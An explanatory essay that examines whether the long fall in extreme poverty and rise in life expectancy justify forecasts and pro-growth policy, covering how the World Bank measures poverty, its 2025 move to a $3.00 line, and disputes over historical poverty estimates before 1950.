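# Is material progress a reliable trend, and should it guide policy?

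## What is claimed when people call progress a trend?

Material progress is improvement in the physical conditions of people's lives, such as how long they live, what they can afford to eat, and whether they have sound housing and a doctor within reach. By most measures humanity has made a great deal of it in the last two centuries. The share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from about 60 percent in 1950 to about 10 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The population grew from 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion over the same years. At the start of the nineteenth century no country had a life expectancy above 40 years, according to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy*. The United Nations projects a world average of 73.8 years for 2026, which is higher than any country's in 1950, according to Voronoi's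 *Ranked* (2026).

Most people who study these figures agree that a large change happened. They disagree more about the word "trend". A statistician can use it for a line through past data and imply nothing about next year. In public argument, people usually mean that some cause produced the improvement and is still at work, so the improvement will continue. Some go on to argue that governments should speed it up.

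### What the figures measure

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. It adopted this line in June 2025, replacing one of $2.15. Its latest figures put 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of humanity, below the line in 2024, and the projected rate for 2026 is 9.8 percent (World Bank, 2026). The Bank uses household surveys and fills the gaps with growth statistics, so its estimates are much less certain for the early decades than for recent ones.

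These dollars are adjusted for purchasing power parity, or PPP, an exchange rate that accounts for price differences so that a dollar buys about the same in every country. A person on $3.00 a day can buy roughly what $3.00 would buy in the United States, which in a country with low prices usually takes far fewer than three dollars at the market rate. Statisticians also count the value of food that farmers grow and eat themselves, as Max Roser, founder of the statistics website Our World in Data, explains in its *Extreme poverty*, so people are not classed as extremely poor simply because they lack cash. The extremely poor consume about $1.95 a day on average, against $22 for the average person worldwide, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. The $3.00 line is very low compared with the poverty lines of rich countries, which are around $30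 a day, and Roser put 84 percent of humanity below that level.

The poverty rate is the share of people below the poverty line, and the poverty count is the number of them. Between 1950 and 1990 the rate fell while the count rose. In 1950, 60 percent of the world's 2.5 billion people were poor, or 1.5 billion. Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025) gives a count of 2.3 billion for 1990, when the rate was a little over 40 percent. The count then fell by about 1.5 billion over the next 35 years. The claim that poverty grew during the Cold War is therefore right about the count, and the claim that it shrank is right about the rate.

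GDP per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. It is also a rough guide to average income, since one person's spending is another person's income. In this debate, "growth" usually means a rise in GDP per person. Because it is an average, it can rise while the poorest households gain nothing, but it still limits how much sharing can raise their incomes. In Madagascar, GDP per person is about the same as it was in 1950, and the average income is below the poverty line, so, as Roser observes, everyone there would be extremely poor even if all incomes were equal.

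Newspapers nearly always report period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. The world figure fell to 71.5 years in 2021, according to The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026), but babies born that year will live that long on average only if they face pandemic death rates at every age. By 2023 the figure had recovered to 73.3 years, just below the 73.4 of 2019, according to the World Health Organization estimates in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026).

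Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in a given year, and it can be much higher than period life expectancy. Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy* gives the example of France, where period life expectancy was 57 years in 1930. Children born there that year lived 69 years on average, because death rates kept falling as they grew up. Nobody knows a cohort's figure for certain until its members have died, so Britain's statistics office, the ONS, fills in the missing years with projected death rates. A cohort figure for today's newborns therefore depends on a forecast of future death rates, usually one in which they keep falling, and citing it as evidence that progress will continue is circular.

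### From the record to the policy

The argument from past progress to present policy has four parts:

1. Living conditions have improved greatly.
2. The improvement is a steady trend.
3. The trend will continue.
4. Policy should therefore keep up the pace, or raise it.

Writers often make all four claims within a couple of sentences. But each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be false even when all the claims above it on the list are true.

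Progress can be large without being steady. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015, and extreme poverty in India began to fall steeply about a decade after it did in China. The World Bank shows that the world's progress is much more modest without those two countries. A smooth global decline can be the sum of a few rapid national declines, each of which ends when a country has hardly any extremely poor people left.

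Two World Bank researchers, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026), measure the unevenness with a score for the speed of progress in *Tracking Progress in Global Development*. The score compares a country's improvement with what countries at the same stage typically achieved. If poverty typically takes ten years to fall from 20 to 15 percent, a country that does it in five years scores 2, and one that takes twenty scores 0.5. They average the scores across countries for six indicators that go back to 1950, including poverty, life expectancy and years of schooling, and find that the world is now developing at its slowest pace in 75 years. They estimate that if the pace had not slowed in the last decade, 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor and life expectancy would be nearly a year longer. The slowdown doesn't make the gains since 1950 any smaller, but it is evidence against calling them steady.

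Even if the fall in poverty had been perfectly regular, extrapolation, which means extending a past pattern into the future, would work only if whatever produced the pattern continued. There is a specific reason to doubt that it will. Mahler (2026), in *Past, Present, and Future*, notes that most of the countries that cut poverty fast have now nearly or completely eliminated it, while more than half of the world's extremely poor people live in countries where poverty has risen over the past ten years. If every country stays on its current path, Mahler projects a global rate of about 15 percent in 2050, or some 600 million more poor people. A projection like this describes what follows from stated assumptions, without predicting that they will hold.

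Part of the problem is that the global rate of extreme poverty can rise even when the rate falls in every country that has any, because populations grow faster in poor countries. Where more than 10 percent of people are extremely poor, the population grows by nearly 2.5 percent a year, against 0.5 percent elsewhere. In a hypothetical world of 8,000 people, 1,000 live in a country where half are extremely poor, and 7,000 live in countries with no extreme poverty, so the global rate is 6.3 percent. If both populations grow at those speeds for 25 years while the poor country's rate falls from 50 to 45 percent, that country will have about 1,850 people, some 830 of them extremely poor, in a world of about 9,800. The global rate will then be 8.5 percent.

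Small changes in pace also move an extrapolated date a long way. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used to project that the world as a whole would reach "very high" development on its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, around 2030. At the current pace the date is around 2060, according to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*.

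Someone who is sure that material progress will continue can still reject a policy of promoting it. The forecast and the policy are in tension. If living conditions will go on improving whatever governments do, governments have no need to push. If they will improve only because governments push, the future depends on choices that nobody has made yet, and past data cannot settle it. Keeping up the pace is also different from raising it, and the record contains no direct evidence about development at twice the speed. A society could also grow richer and healthier every year while accumulating the means to destroy itself, and its poverty and mortality statistics would not show the danger until it used those means.

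### Who holds what

Julian Simon, an American economist, came closest to claiming that improvement will go on without end. In 1995 he wrote that progressive trends would continue past 2100 "and indefinitely". In his long-run forecast, which the magazine Reason quotes, he predicted better material conditions for "most people, in most countries, most of the time", with most of humanity at or above the Western living standards of his day within a century or two. He relied on an economic argument as well as past trends. He argued that scarcity raises prices, high prices lead people to look for solutions, and in a free society somebody finds one that leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. He also conceded that war or some new pollution "may finish us off", which is a large exception to his claim that progress will continue indefinitely. The British science writer Matt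 Ridley, who calls his outlook rational optimism, likewise expects living standards to keep rising.

Readers often place the psychologist Steven Pinker in the same camp. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, describes Pinker's 2018 book as a case for a "ratchet of progress", which implies that progress doesn't reverse. Pinker is more guarded. In Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he calls progress the result of solving problems and adds, "How things turn out in the future depends entirely on what we do now." He prefers the word "possibilist" to "optimist", according to Pacific Standard's *Steven Pinker’s Radical Brand of ‘Contingent Optimism’*. Still, he does some forecasting in the Quillette essay, where he says that the forces of modernity have "gained too much momentum" for anyone to reverse them overnight.

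Roser defends the record of progress as firmly as Pinker does, but he expects the fall in extreme poverty to stop. He wrote in 2025 that, on current trends, the number of people in extreme poverty will fall slightly until 2030 and then rise, because most of the poorest people now live in economies that have not grown. Stagnant countries have started growing before, and he stresses that his projections are "not predictions". In another essay for Our World in Data, he argues that the world needs much more growth, since 62 percent of people live on less than $10 a day. His argument rests on the fear that progress will stall without growth, so it does not assume that the trend will continue.

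Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, draws the strongest policy conclusion. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declares that "growth is progress", that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that we should pursue accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He holds that any slowing of artificial intelligence will lead to deaths, lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and names Simon and Ridley among his "patron saints". The awkwardness between forecast and policy also appears in his manifesto, where he claims that the machine of markets and invention "never ends" but that people must deliberately drive it on to keep it from ending.

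Critics raise two separate objections. The anthropologist Jason Hickel disputes the record itself. He argues that the World Bank's poverty line is too low to mark the end of serious poverty, and that the data for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries are too thin to support the claim of a long global decline in poverty. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom accept that life has improved but deny that this shows humanity to be safe from an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Anyone alive to look back would find that humanity had survived, whether the danger had been small or large. Ord adds that the gravest risks come from powers that people acquired only recently, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, or are still acquiring, as with advanced AI. Most of the two centuries of rising life expectancy passed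 before any of these existed.

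## How is extreme poverty measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

The World Bank estimates how many people live at each level of income, then counts those below $3.00 a day as extremely poor. Hickel objects that the income data are thin and that the poverty line is too low. In June 2025 the Bank revised both its income estimates and the line. It found that the poorest people were better off than it had thought, but the number counted as extremely poor still rose because the Bank had also raised the line.

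### From an interview to a global count

To measure extreme poverty, interviewers visit a nationally representative sample of households. In most poor countries they ask what the household consumed, and in rich countries they ask about its income after tax. Income surveys generally find more extreme poverty, since a retired person living on savings can have no income but still consumes food and other goods. This difference has little effect on the global count, because almost all extremely poor people live in countries that measure consumption, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025).

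Poverty figures depend heavily on the design of the questionnaire. People report different amounts of food in a diary than from memory, and their answers from memory differ depending on whether they are asked about the past seven days or the past thirty. Some surveys count the rental value of a home the family owns, and others don't. *Constructing Comparable Global Poverty Trends* (Mahler, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes of this kind have sometimes raised a country's measured consumption by more than 50 percent. *The Impact of Questionnaire Design on Global Poverty*, by Mahler, Lakner and colleagues at the World Bank, calls the data underlying poverty rates "fundamentally not comparable".

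Statisticians then divide each household's total by the number of people in it, which assumes that families share everything equally. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, cites evidence from China and Africa in *The parlous state of poverty eradication* (2020) that women and men in the same household often consume different amounts. Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah point out in *Identifying the Poor* (2022) that the division also assumes people save nothing by living together. Six people can share one stove, so the method makes large families look poorer relative to small ones than they are.

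Next the Bank adjusts the amounts for inflation and converts them into PPP dollars. The conversion rates come from an international price survey, which covered 176 countries in its 2021 round, according to the World Bank. Living in low-income countries turned out to be cheaper than the 2017 round had indicated, so switching to the new rates slightly raised measured incomes there.

Few countries run a survey every year, but the Bank needs a figure for each country in each year. After the latest survey, it assumes that living standards have grown in line with the national accounts, the official statistics on the whole economy. It uses growth in GDP per person for poorer countries and in household spending per person for richer ones. Where the survey measured consumption, the Bank applies only 70 percent of the growth, reasoning that people probably save the rest. If GDP per person grows by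 4 percent, it raises its estimate of every household's consumption by 2.8 percent, so inequality stays as it was in the last survey. For a year between two surveys, it combines both and gives more weight to the nearer one.

The Bank relies heavily on this rule. Three in five low- and middle-income economies last surveyed poverty more than five years ago, according to Mahler (2026) in *Measuring Progress*.

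Another 47 economies, with less than 3 percent of the world's people, lack the data even for this. The World Bank used to assign them their region's average poverty rate. In September it began to predict their incomes from a few variables that nearly every country reports (World Bank 2025). This raised the estimated global poverty rate slightly, because countries without data tend to be poorer than their neighbours.

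Finally, the Bank weights each country's rate by its population and adds up the results. It considers a region adequately covered if at least half its people live in countries surveyed within three years of the date in question. In the June update by the World Bank (2025), Sub-Saharan Africa fell just short for 2022, at 48.8 percent, largely because Nigeria had no recent survey. When Nigeria's data became available, they raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in Western and Central Africa by 15.6 million.

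Surveys also seldom include homeless people, refugees, nomadic herders and live-in domestic workers, who are often poor. Alston cites an estimate that surveys and censuses systematically leave out more than 350 million people.

### What growth does to the rate

A simple model shows how growth changes the poverty rate. Suppose that incomes in a country follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes form a bell curve, so that most incomes are modest and a few are very large. The distribution is then fixed by the mean and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has everything. The share of people below a poverty line z is

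Φ((ln z − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, σ = √2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + Gini) / 2), and μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2.

If the mean is $3.50 a day and the Gini is 0.5, then σ is about 0.95 and μ about 0.80. For a line of $3.00, the expression in brackets is 0.32, and 62 percent of people are poor even though the average income is above the line. If every income doubles, the mean is $7.00, the expression is −0.41, and 34 percent are poor. Another doubling, to $14.00, lowers the rate to 13 percent. The first doubling reduces the rate by 28 percentage points and the second by 21.

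These results hold only if inequality stays fixed. If the mean doubled to $7.00, 34 percent would be poor with inequality unchanged, 45 percent if the Gini rose to 0.6, and 22 percent if it fell to 0.4. The Bank also assumes fixed inequality for the years after each country's latest survey, so until the next survey it can't tell whether growth has reached the poor.

The Bank's rule that consumption grows 70 percent as fast as GDP per person also affects the poverty estimates. If GDP per person grew by 4 percent a year, it would double in about 18 years, but under this rule consumption would rise by only 64 percent, to a mean of $5.75, and 42 percent of people would still be poor.

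Real incomes don't follow a lognormal curve exactly. In *Raising the Bar*, Pritchett and Viarengo (2026) fitted such curves to several countries and estimated that 11 percent of Pakistanis and 4.4 percent of Indonesians were below the old $2.15 line. They give the World Bank's own figures as under 5 and under 2 percent. The model can evidently exaggerate poverty considerably where few people are poor. The Bank avoids this particular error by applying its growth rates to the incomes in the surveys.

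### Why the line rose to $3.00

The World Bank sets its extreme poverty line at the median of the poverty lines that governments of low-income countries use, rather than by working out what a person needs and pricing it. It describes the result as poverty "by the standards of the world's poorest countries" and says that it has measured the same thing since 1990 (World Bank, 2025).

National lines can't be compared directly, because governments set them in local currency and often vary them by region or family size. The Bank therefore finds the line that would produce the official poverty rate in its own data. Ethiopia's government counted 23.5 percent of its people as poor in 2015. In the Bank's data, 23.5 percent of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less that year, so the Bank treats $2.59 as Ethiopia's line. It had such lines for 23 low-income countries, ranging from about $1.50 to $5.00.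 The Bank rounded the median, $3.04, to $3.00.

Inflation explains only a small part of the rise in the international poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00. American prices rose by 11 percent between 2017 and 2021, which would have taken the line to $2.38, and the new PPP rates would have taken it to $2.46. Most of the remaining 54 cents came from governments raising their own poverty lines, especially in West Africa. Burkina Faso's went from $2.16 to $3.04, and Mali's from $1.95 to $3.41.

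Some governments raised their national poverty lines because better surveys recorded more of what people were already consuming, not because they had become more generous in deciding who was poor. In 12 countries that improved their surveys, measured consumption rose by 46 percent on average, according to the World Bank's *How improved household surveys influence national and international poverty lines*. In the ten of them with data on national lines, governments raised those lines by an average of 50 percent, and national poverty rates showed no systematic change. Against the old international line, however, measured poverty fell sharply with the better surveys. In Guinea-Bissau, the rate was 67 percent in the old survey and 22 percent in the new one.

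Raising the international line corrected much of this. The study behind the new line, *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), treats the revised national lines as a response to better measurement. But countries that still use old questionnaires record too little consumption and are now measured against a line based largely on better surveys, so their poverty probably looks worse than it is.

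The new poverty line also explains why the count of poor people rose even though the new data showed higher incomes. Before the revision, the Bank estimated that 692 million people were extremely poor in 2024. The new data, including India's first consumption survey in over a decade, raised the estimated income at the top of the world's poorest tenth by 16 percent after inflation. If the line had risen only with inflation, the count would have fallen to about 540 million, according to Our World in Data. The higher line added about 277 million people, bringing the total to 817 million, 125 million more than before the revision.

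The revision also changed the estimates of where the poor live. The Bank's estimate for South Asia in 2022 fell from 186 million people to about 142 million, mainly because of the Indian survey, while its estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa rose from 448 million to 559 million. Figures published before June 2025 use a different poverty line from later ones, so comparing the two may show a rise in poverty that never happened.

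### How much the estimates move

The World Bank revises its figures about twice a year, as the entries in its *Data Updates* (2026) show. The estimates below all refer to 2024 and use the $3.00 line.

| Published | Extremely poor people in 2024 | Share of world population | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 817 million | 10.0% | New line, prices and surveys |
| September 2025 | 839 million | 10.3% | New survey in Nigeria |
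| March 2026 | 847 million | 10.4% | New survey in Pakistan |
| September 2026 | 824 million | 10.1% | New survey in South Asia |

In March, the World Bank (2026) raised its count of people in extreme poverty by 21 million in the region that includes Pakistan, although changes elsewhere offset most of the increase. In September, a new survey replaced an extrapolation in South Asia, and the count fell by 22.5 million.

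These revisions change the total by 3 percent or less, but they are large compared with recent progress. The World Bank expects the global rate to fall by 0.3 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, and the September revision alone changed its 2024 estimate by the same amount. A reported change of a few tenths of a percentage point over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that poverty rose or fell.

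Country trends can mislead by much more. In Viet Nam, the official series shows extreme poverty falling from 17.6 percent in 2008 to 5.2 percent in 2010. Between those surveys, statisticians began to count the rental value of people's own homes and the use of durable goods such as vehicles. Mahler and colleagues estimated the 2008 rate using only the 2010 survey and national growth, and got 6.4 percent, so most of the apparent fall probably came from the new method.

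They repeated the exercise in three ways for every country with data. The global decline from 1981 to 2024 hardly changed, which is good evidence that changing questionnaires did not produce it. But in Sub-Saharan Africa, poverty fell slightly between 2014 and 2019 in the official series and rose slightly in the adjusted ones.

India matters most because of its size. The Bank estimates that extreme poverty there fell from 27.1 percent in 2011–12 to 5.3 percent in 2022–23, but the survey changed in between. The Bank adjusted the earlier figures to match the new method, so the new questionnaire alone does not explain the fall, but the size of the fall depends on that adjustment. The India Forum's *What Lies Behind the World Bank’s Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* includes the complaint that the Bank and the Indian government will keep publicising such numbers behind dense methods unless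 someone questions them.

### Is the line too low?

Even with better surveys, people would still disagree about where to draw the poverty line. When Hickel wrote *A letter to Steven Pinker*, the World Bank's line was $1.90 a day in 2011 prices. He pointed out that the Bank counted about 700 million poor people, while the UN's food agency counted 815 million who did not get enough calories for even minimal activity. He argued that the line is too low if people above it can't afford to eat properly. He preferred $7.40 a day, an estimate of what people need to reach a normal life expectancy.

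Pinker had answered that the trend is the same wherever one draws the poverty line. He was right that the share of people in poverty also fell at $7.40 a day, from 71 percent in 1981 to 58 percent in 2013. But that fall is far less impressive than the one at the lower line, and the number of people below $7.40 rose from 3.2 billion to 4.2 billion.

Alston objected that the line is not based on a direct assessment of what people need. He cited the economist Robert Allen, who used a cost-of-basic-needs measure. This counts people as poor if they cannot afford a fixed basket of necessities at local prices. Allen's basket contained the cheapest balanced diet of 2,100 calories a day, along with fuel, clothing and three square metres of housing. His line for developing countries was $2.63 in 2011 prices, well above the Bank's $1.90, and his method found 1.5 times as many poor people. American prices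 rose by about a fifth over the next decade, so $2.63 is roughly $3.17 in 2021 prices. The Bank's new line is much closer to that, so this objection is now much weaker, but Alston's broader point that people need far more than bare subsistence to live with dignity still holds.

Lant Pritchett was a junior economist at the Bank when it first proposed its line, and he recalls in an interview with VoxDev that he thought it far too low. Pritchett (2003), *Who is not Poor*, proposed about $15 a day. He and Viarengo now propose $21.50 in 2017 prices, ten times the old $2.15. They object that a poverty count gives no weight to gains above the line. The poorest 3 percent or so of Indonesians live near $2.15, and once they pass it, their further gains count for nothing, just like those of a typical Dane, who consumes 30 times more. Pritchett and Viarengo estimated the level at which people have reached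 a decent material standard, or at which extra money adds little to their welfare, and most of their estimates were around $21.50 or higher.

Max Roser's colleagues at Our World in Data argue that the low line directs attention to the people in most need, though they also call $3.00 an extremely low benchmark and welcome its rise. When mean income in the lognormal country doubles from $3.50 to $7.00, the poverty rate falls from 62 to 34 percent at a $3.00 line, but only from 99 to 95 percent at $21.50. A government that looked only at the higher line could miss a large improvement in poor people's lives, or an equally large loss.

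A low poverty line can also be politically useful. According to Asterisk's *Between the Lines*, the British social researcher Seebohm Rowntree, who studied poverty more than a century ago, chose a harsh line so that no reasonable person could oppose helping those below it. He knew that people just above it might still be unable to stay healthy, so he also counted the poor using slightly higher lines.

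Few people in this dispute want only one poverty line. Pritchett and Viarengo would keep the Bank's line as a lower bound. According to an essay by Hickel on the website Resilience, Roser agreed in a private message that "higher poverty lines are important to use". The Bank also publishes counts at $4.20 and $8.30, the typical national lines of lower- and upper-middle-income countries, but it gives the $3.00 line most prominence. Hickel and Alston object to this emphasis because people who hear that extreme poverty is disappearing may conclude that poverty in general is disappearing too.

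## How poor was the world before 1950?

Household surveys cover enough countries to support a global poverty figure only from 1981. For earlier years, economic historians reconstruct incomes from records of harvests, prices and wages, and their results differ widely. Researchers who work back from national income estimate that at least three-quarters of humanity was extremely poor in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue from wages, heights and deaths that poverty on that scale was never normal, and that conquest and colonial rule produced much of it. If they are right, part of the later fall in poverty was a recovery from a collapse, and projecting that fall into the future would exaggerate the pace of progress.

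### Working back from national income

The familiar chart of extreme poverty since 1820 joins two kinds of data. It uses the World Bank's survey-based estimates from 1981 onwards. Martin Ravallion, an economist who helped create the Bank's first dollar-a-day line, added the figures for earlier years from Bourguignon and Morrisson's *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002). Pinker later gave an updated version a central place in *Enlightenment Now*.

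François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, two French economists, were mainly studying inequality. For each country they needed the population, GDP per person and how income was distributed. The population and GDP figures came from Angus Maddison, the economic historian who first compiled consistent series back to 1820. They divided the world into 33 countries and groups of countries, and split each one into eleven income groups, nine with a tenth of the people each and two at the top with a twentieth each. They assumed that everyone in a group had the same income. If a country's GDP per person was $500 a year in 1990 prices, roughly their figure for China and India in the early nineteenth century, and the poorest tenth received 3 percent of all income, each person in that tenth would have 30 percent of the average, or $150 a year.

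"Inequality Among World Citizens: 1820–1992" sets its poverty line so that about 1.3 billion people are extremely poor in 1992, the number found by studies using $1 a day in 1985 prices, and applies the same line to all earlier years. The paper therefore assumes the 1992 level and estimates only the path leading to it. It estimates that the share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from 84 percent in 1820 to 66 percent in 1910, 55 percent in 1950 and 24 percent in 1992. The number of extremely poor people rose from 887 million in 1820 to nearly 1.4 billion in 1950.

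The early data are weak. For many countries in Eastern Europe and outside Europe, Maddison's series began only between 1870 and 1913, so Bourguignon and Morrisson extended them back to 1820 using growth rates from comparable neighbours. Where they had no data on a country's income distribution, they used that of a similar country, a choice they admit was arbitrary. They put 46 African countries into a single group. They also used GDP per person in place of household income, although GDP includes investment and other spending that never reaches households.

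To see how much errors could matter, they added random mistakes to the data, with a standard deviation of 10 percent for nineteenth-century GDP, and recalculated the results many times. The standard error of the 1820 poverty rate was only about one percentage point. The true uncertainty must be much larger, because they drew each country's error separately, and overestimates in some countries tended to cancel underestimates in others. Critics of the chart allege a mistake that pushes every country's figure in the same direction, which would not cancel.

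### Pricing what people need

A fixed dollar line causes another problem over two centuries, because PPP rates reflect prices across the whole economy, while poor people spend most of their money on food and fuel, whose prices can move differently. Allen (2017), in *Absolute Poverty*, avoids PPP conversion by using local prices to measure the cost of basic needs. Alston cited this measure against the World Bank's line.

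To find the cheapest adequate diet, Allen uses linear programming, a method for finding the lowest cost that satisfies a set of requirements:

minimise Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ, subject to Σᵢ nⱼᵢFᵢ ≥ Rⱼ for every nutrient j, and Fᵢ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the price of food i, Fᵢ is the amount of that food in the diet, nⱼᵢ is the amount of nutrient j in one unit of food i, and Rⱼ is the amount of nutrient j a person needs. When wheat becomes expensive and maize stays cheap, the solution shifts towards maize. Allen then adds the cost of non-food necessities.

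In 1945 the economist George Stigler posed the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest diet that meets nutritional needs. At 1939 American prices, the cheapest diet for a year consisted of wheat flour, dried beans, cabbage, evaporated milk and spinach, according to Allen's 2016 draft of *Absolute Poverty*. Stigler thought it absurd to recommend such a diet to anyone. Ravallion makes a similar objection to Allen, according to the American Economic Association's *Reconsidering the poverty line* (2017): people in the poorest countries may find a least-cost diet just as unacceptable as people in rich countries would. Allen answers that if his diets were unrealistically frugal, his poverty lines would be lower than the World Bank's, and almost all of them are higher.

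In *Global extreme poverty*, Michail Moatsos, an economic historian at Utrecht University, extended the method to the whole world since 1820. He used food prices that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, collected every October from 1924 to 2008. Where he lacked these prices, he adjusted the poverty line with a general index of consumer prices. To estimate incomes, he started from the averages in recent household surveys and worked backwards using national accounts, assuming that before 1950 household incomes grew at the same rate as the economy. His estimates therefore still depend on historical GDP, although they do not use the dollar line.

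He estimates that 76 percent of humanity was extremely poor in 1820. The World Bank's old $1.90 line gives 79 percent for the same year. By his count, the number of extremely poor people rose from 757 million in 1820 to a peak of 2 billion in 1995, then fell to 764 million in 2018. The table shows when the global rate passed successive levels in each series.

| Global rate fell below | Bourguignon and Morrisson, dollar line | Moatsos, basic needs |
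|---|---|---|
| 70% | between 1890 and 1910 | 1873 |
| 60% | between 1910 and 1929 | 1897 |
| 50% | between 1950 and 1960 | 1955 |
| 40% | between 1960 and 1970 | 1977 |
| 30% | between 1980 and 1992 | 1997 |

Poverty estimates based on basic needs are lower than the dollar figures for the nineteenth century and higher for the late twentieth. The two series are closest in the middle of the twentieth century.

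Moatsos grades his data from 1 to 4, and every region gets the worst grade for both 1820 and 1870. Before 1884, his baskets of basic needs cover countries with only about 23 percent of the world's people. He filled many gaps with the trend from countries in the same region that had data. For Eastern Europe in the early nineteenth century, the only such country was Poland. The subtitle of Moatsos (2022), in *Long-Run Trends and Confidence Intervals in the Cost of Basic Needs*, describes the work as "a ballpark approach".

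Allen's own historical estimates are far lower than Moatsos's. In *Poverty and the Labor Market*, Allen (2020) finds that about a quarter of English people were extremely poor in the late Middle Ages and fewer than 10 percent in 1688. He also estimates that about a quarter of people in northern India were extremely poor in the early nineteenth century. Moatsos estimates that 80 percent of Britons and 65 percent of Indians were extremely poor in 1820.

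Allen and Moatsos both price a basket of necessities, but they estimate incomes differently and put different things in the basket. Allen used evidence from the period itself: social tables for England, which list the country's classes with their numbers and incomes, and East India Company consumption surveys from Bihar for India. He also assumed that people before about 1840 needed less cloth and lighting, because social expectations were lower. Moatsos worked back from modern surveys, and his British poverty line is just under $5 a day throughout the nineteenth century, compared with about $1.90 for India. He therefore finds more extreme poverty in Britain than in India at a time when British output per person was about three times India's, which is hard to believe. Allen's Indian figure is also uncertain, because Bihar may not have been typical.

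If Allen is right about those two countries, Moatsos's global rate for 1820 drops from 76 to roughly 65 percent. Lowering it much further would require new evidence on China, home to 288 million of the 757 million people he counts as extremely poor.

### What national income leaves out

Our World in Data has written that the vast majority of people before the industrial era lived in what we now call extreme poverty. Hickel criticizes this claim and the chart behind it in *Extreme poverty isn't natural, it's created*. He and Dylan Sullivan object mainly to the use of GDP. When a colonial government encloses a forest for timber, GDP rises, but the villagers who gathered food and fuel there are worse off. Sullivan and Hickel note that Indian GDP per person rose by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions of people. They also quote Ravallion, who acknowledges that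 national accounts in developing economies miss much household production. As such work moves into the market, it enters the accounts and makes growth look faster than it was.

Joe Hasell and Max Roser defended the long-run figures in Our World in Data's *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* (2019). They call it a misunderstanding that historians count only money. Historians know that most people once grew their own food, and they include its value in income. For medieval England, researchers estimated the area under crops, the yields and the number of animals, so the grain a family kept for itself counts as income just like the grain it sold.

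This answer works well for harvests in a country with rich records. It is weaker for foraging, common land and colonies with poor records, where mistakes would make the past look poorer than it was. For example, if poor households in a former colony now consume $4.50 a day and GDP per person has tripled since 1820, working backwards gives them $1.50 a day in 1820, below the $1.90 line. But if part of the measured growth was only household work entering the accounts, and consumption really doubled, they had $2.25, above the line.

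Hasell and Roser also argue that the scarcity of African data hardly affects the global poverty rate. Africa had 8 percent of the world's people, so even if no African had been poor, the global rate would have been at most 8 points lower. The arithmetic is correct, and by the same reasoning India and China largely determine the global rate, because they had half of the world's people in 1800. Allen's estimate for India is about a third of Moatsos's.

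### Wages, heights and deaths since 1500

Since direct data on poverty don't exist for most places before the twentieth century, Sullivan and Hickel use three substitutes: the wages of unskilled urban labourers, the average height of adult men, and death rates. They compare wages with the price of a subsistence basket through the welfare ratio:

welfare ratio = (250 × daily wage) / (4 × yearly cost of one person's basket)

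At a ratio of 1, a labourer who works 250 days a year can just support a family of four. Allen found that in modern countries with a ratio between 1 and 2, an average of about 18 percent of people fall below the basic-needs line, compared with about 36 percent where the ratio is below 1. If the same relationship held in the past, a ratio above 1 rules out poverty rates of 80 or 90 percent, but a substantial minority could still have been poor.

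They find that labourers in every region usually earned enough to stay above the line, except in periods of famine, war or dispossession. They also find a long decline in each region after it joined what they call the capitalist world-system. They take the dates from the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who places the start of that system in Europe between about 1450 and 1640.

| Region | Before the decline | The decline | Recovery, by their dating |
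|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Europe | High wages in the fifteenth century | Falling wages from the sixteenth century | 1880s |
| Rest of Europe | High wages in the fifteenth century | Steeper fall than in the northwest | Mostly after 1945 |
| Latin America | Mexican wages more than twice the line in the eighteenth century | Mexican wages down about 70% by 1810 | From the 1940s |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghanaian wages above the line around 1700 | Ghanaian wages down 81% from the 1720s to the 1860s | 1950s |
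| South Asia | Indian wages generally above the line before colonial rule | Wages often below the line in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries | Partial, from about 1950 |
| China | Wages about 1.5 times the line in the early eighteenth century | Falling wages, especially in the nineteenth century | After 1949 |

Heights and deaths mostly follow the same pattern. Western Europe had 16 famine years in the fifteenth century, 61 in the seventeenth and 6 in the twentieth. Europeans born in the 1850s were considerably shorter than Germans and Poles of the sixteenth century. In China, average male height fell by 2.2 centimetres after the Opium Wars, when Britain forced the country open to trade, and great famines became several times more frequent. Africa fits this pattern less well. Average male height there rose from 161 to 168 centimetres between the 1780s and 1850, and Sullivan and Hickel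 can't tell whether this was progress or a recovery from the worst years of the slave trade.

Their estimate of excess deaths in colonial India depends heavily on which death rate is used as the baseline. They estimate about 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920 if the baseline is India's death rate in the 1880s, and 165 million between 1881 and 1920 if it is England's in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

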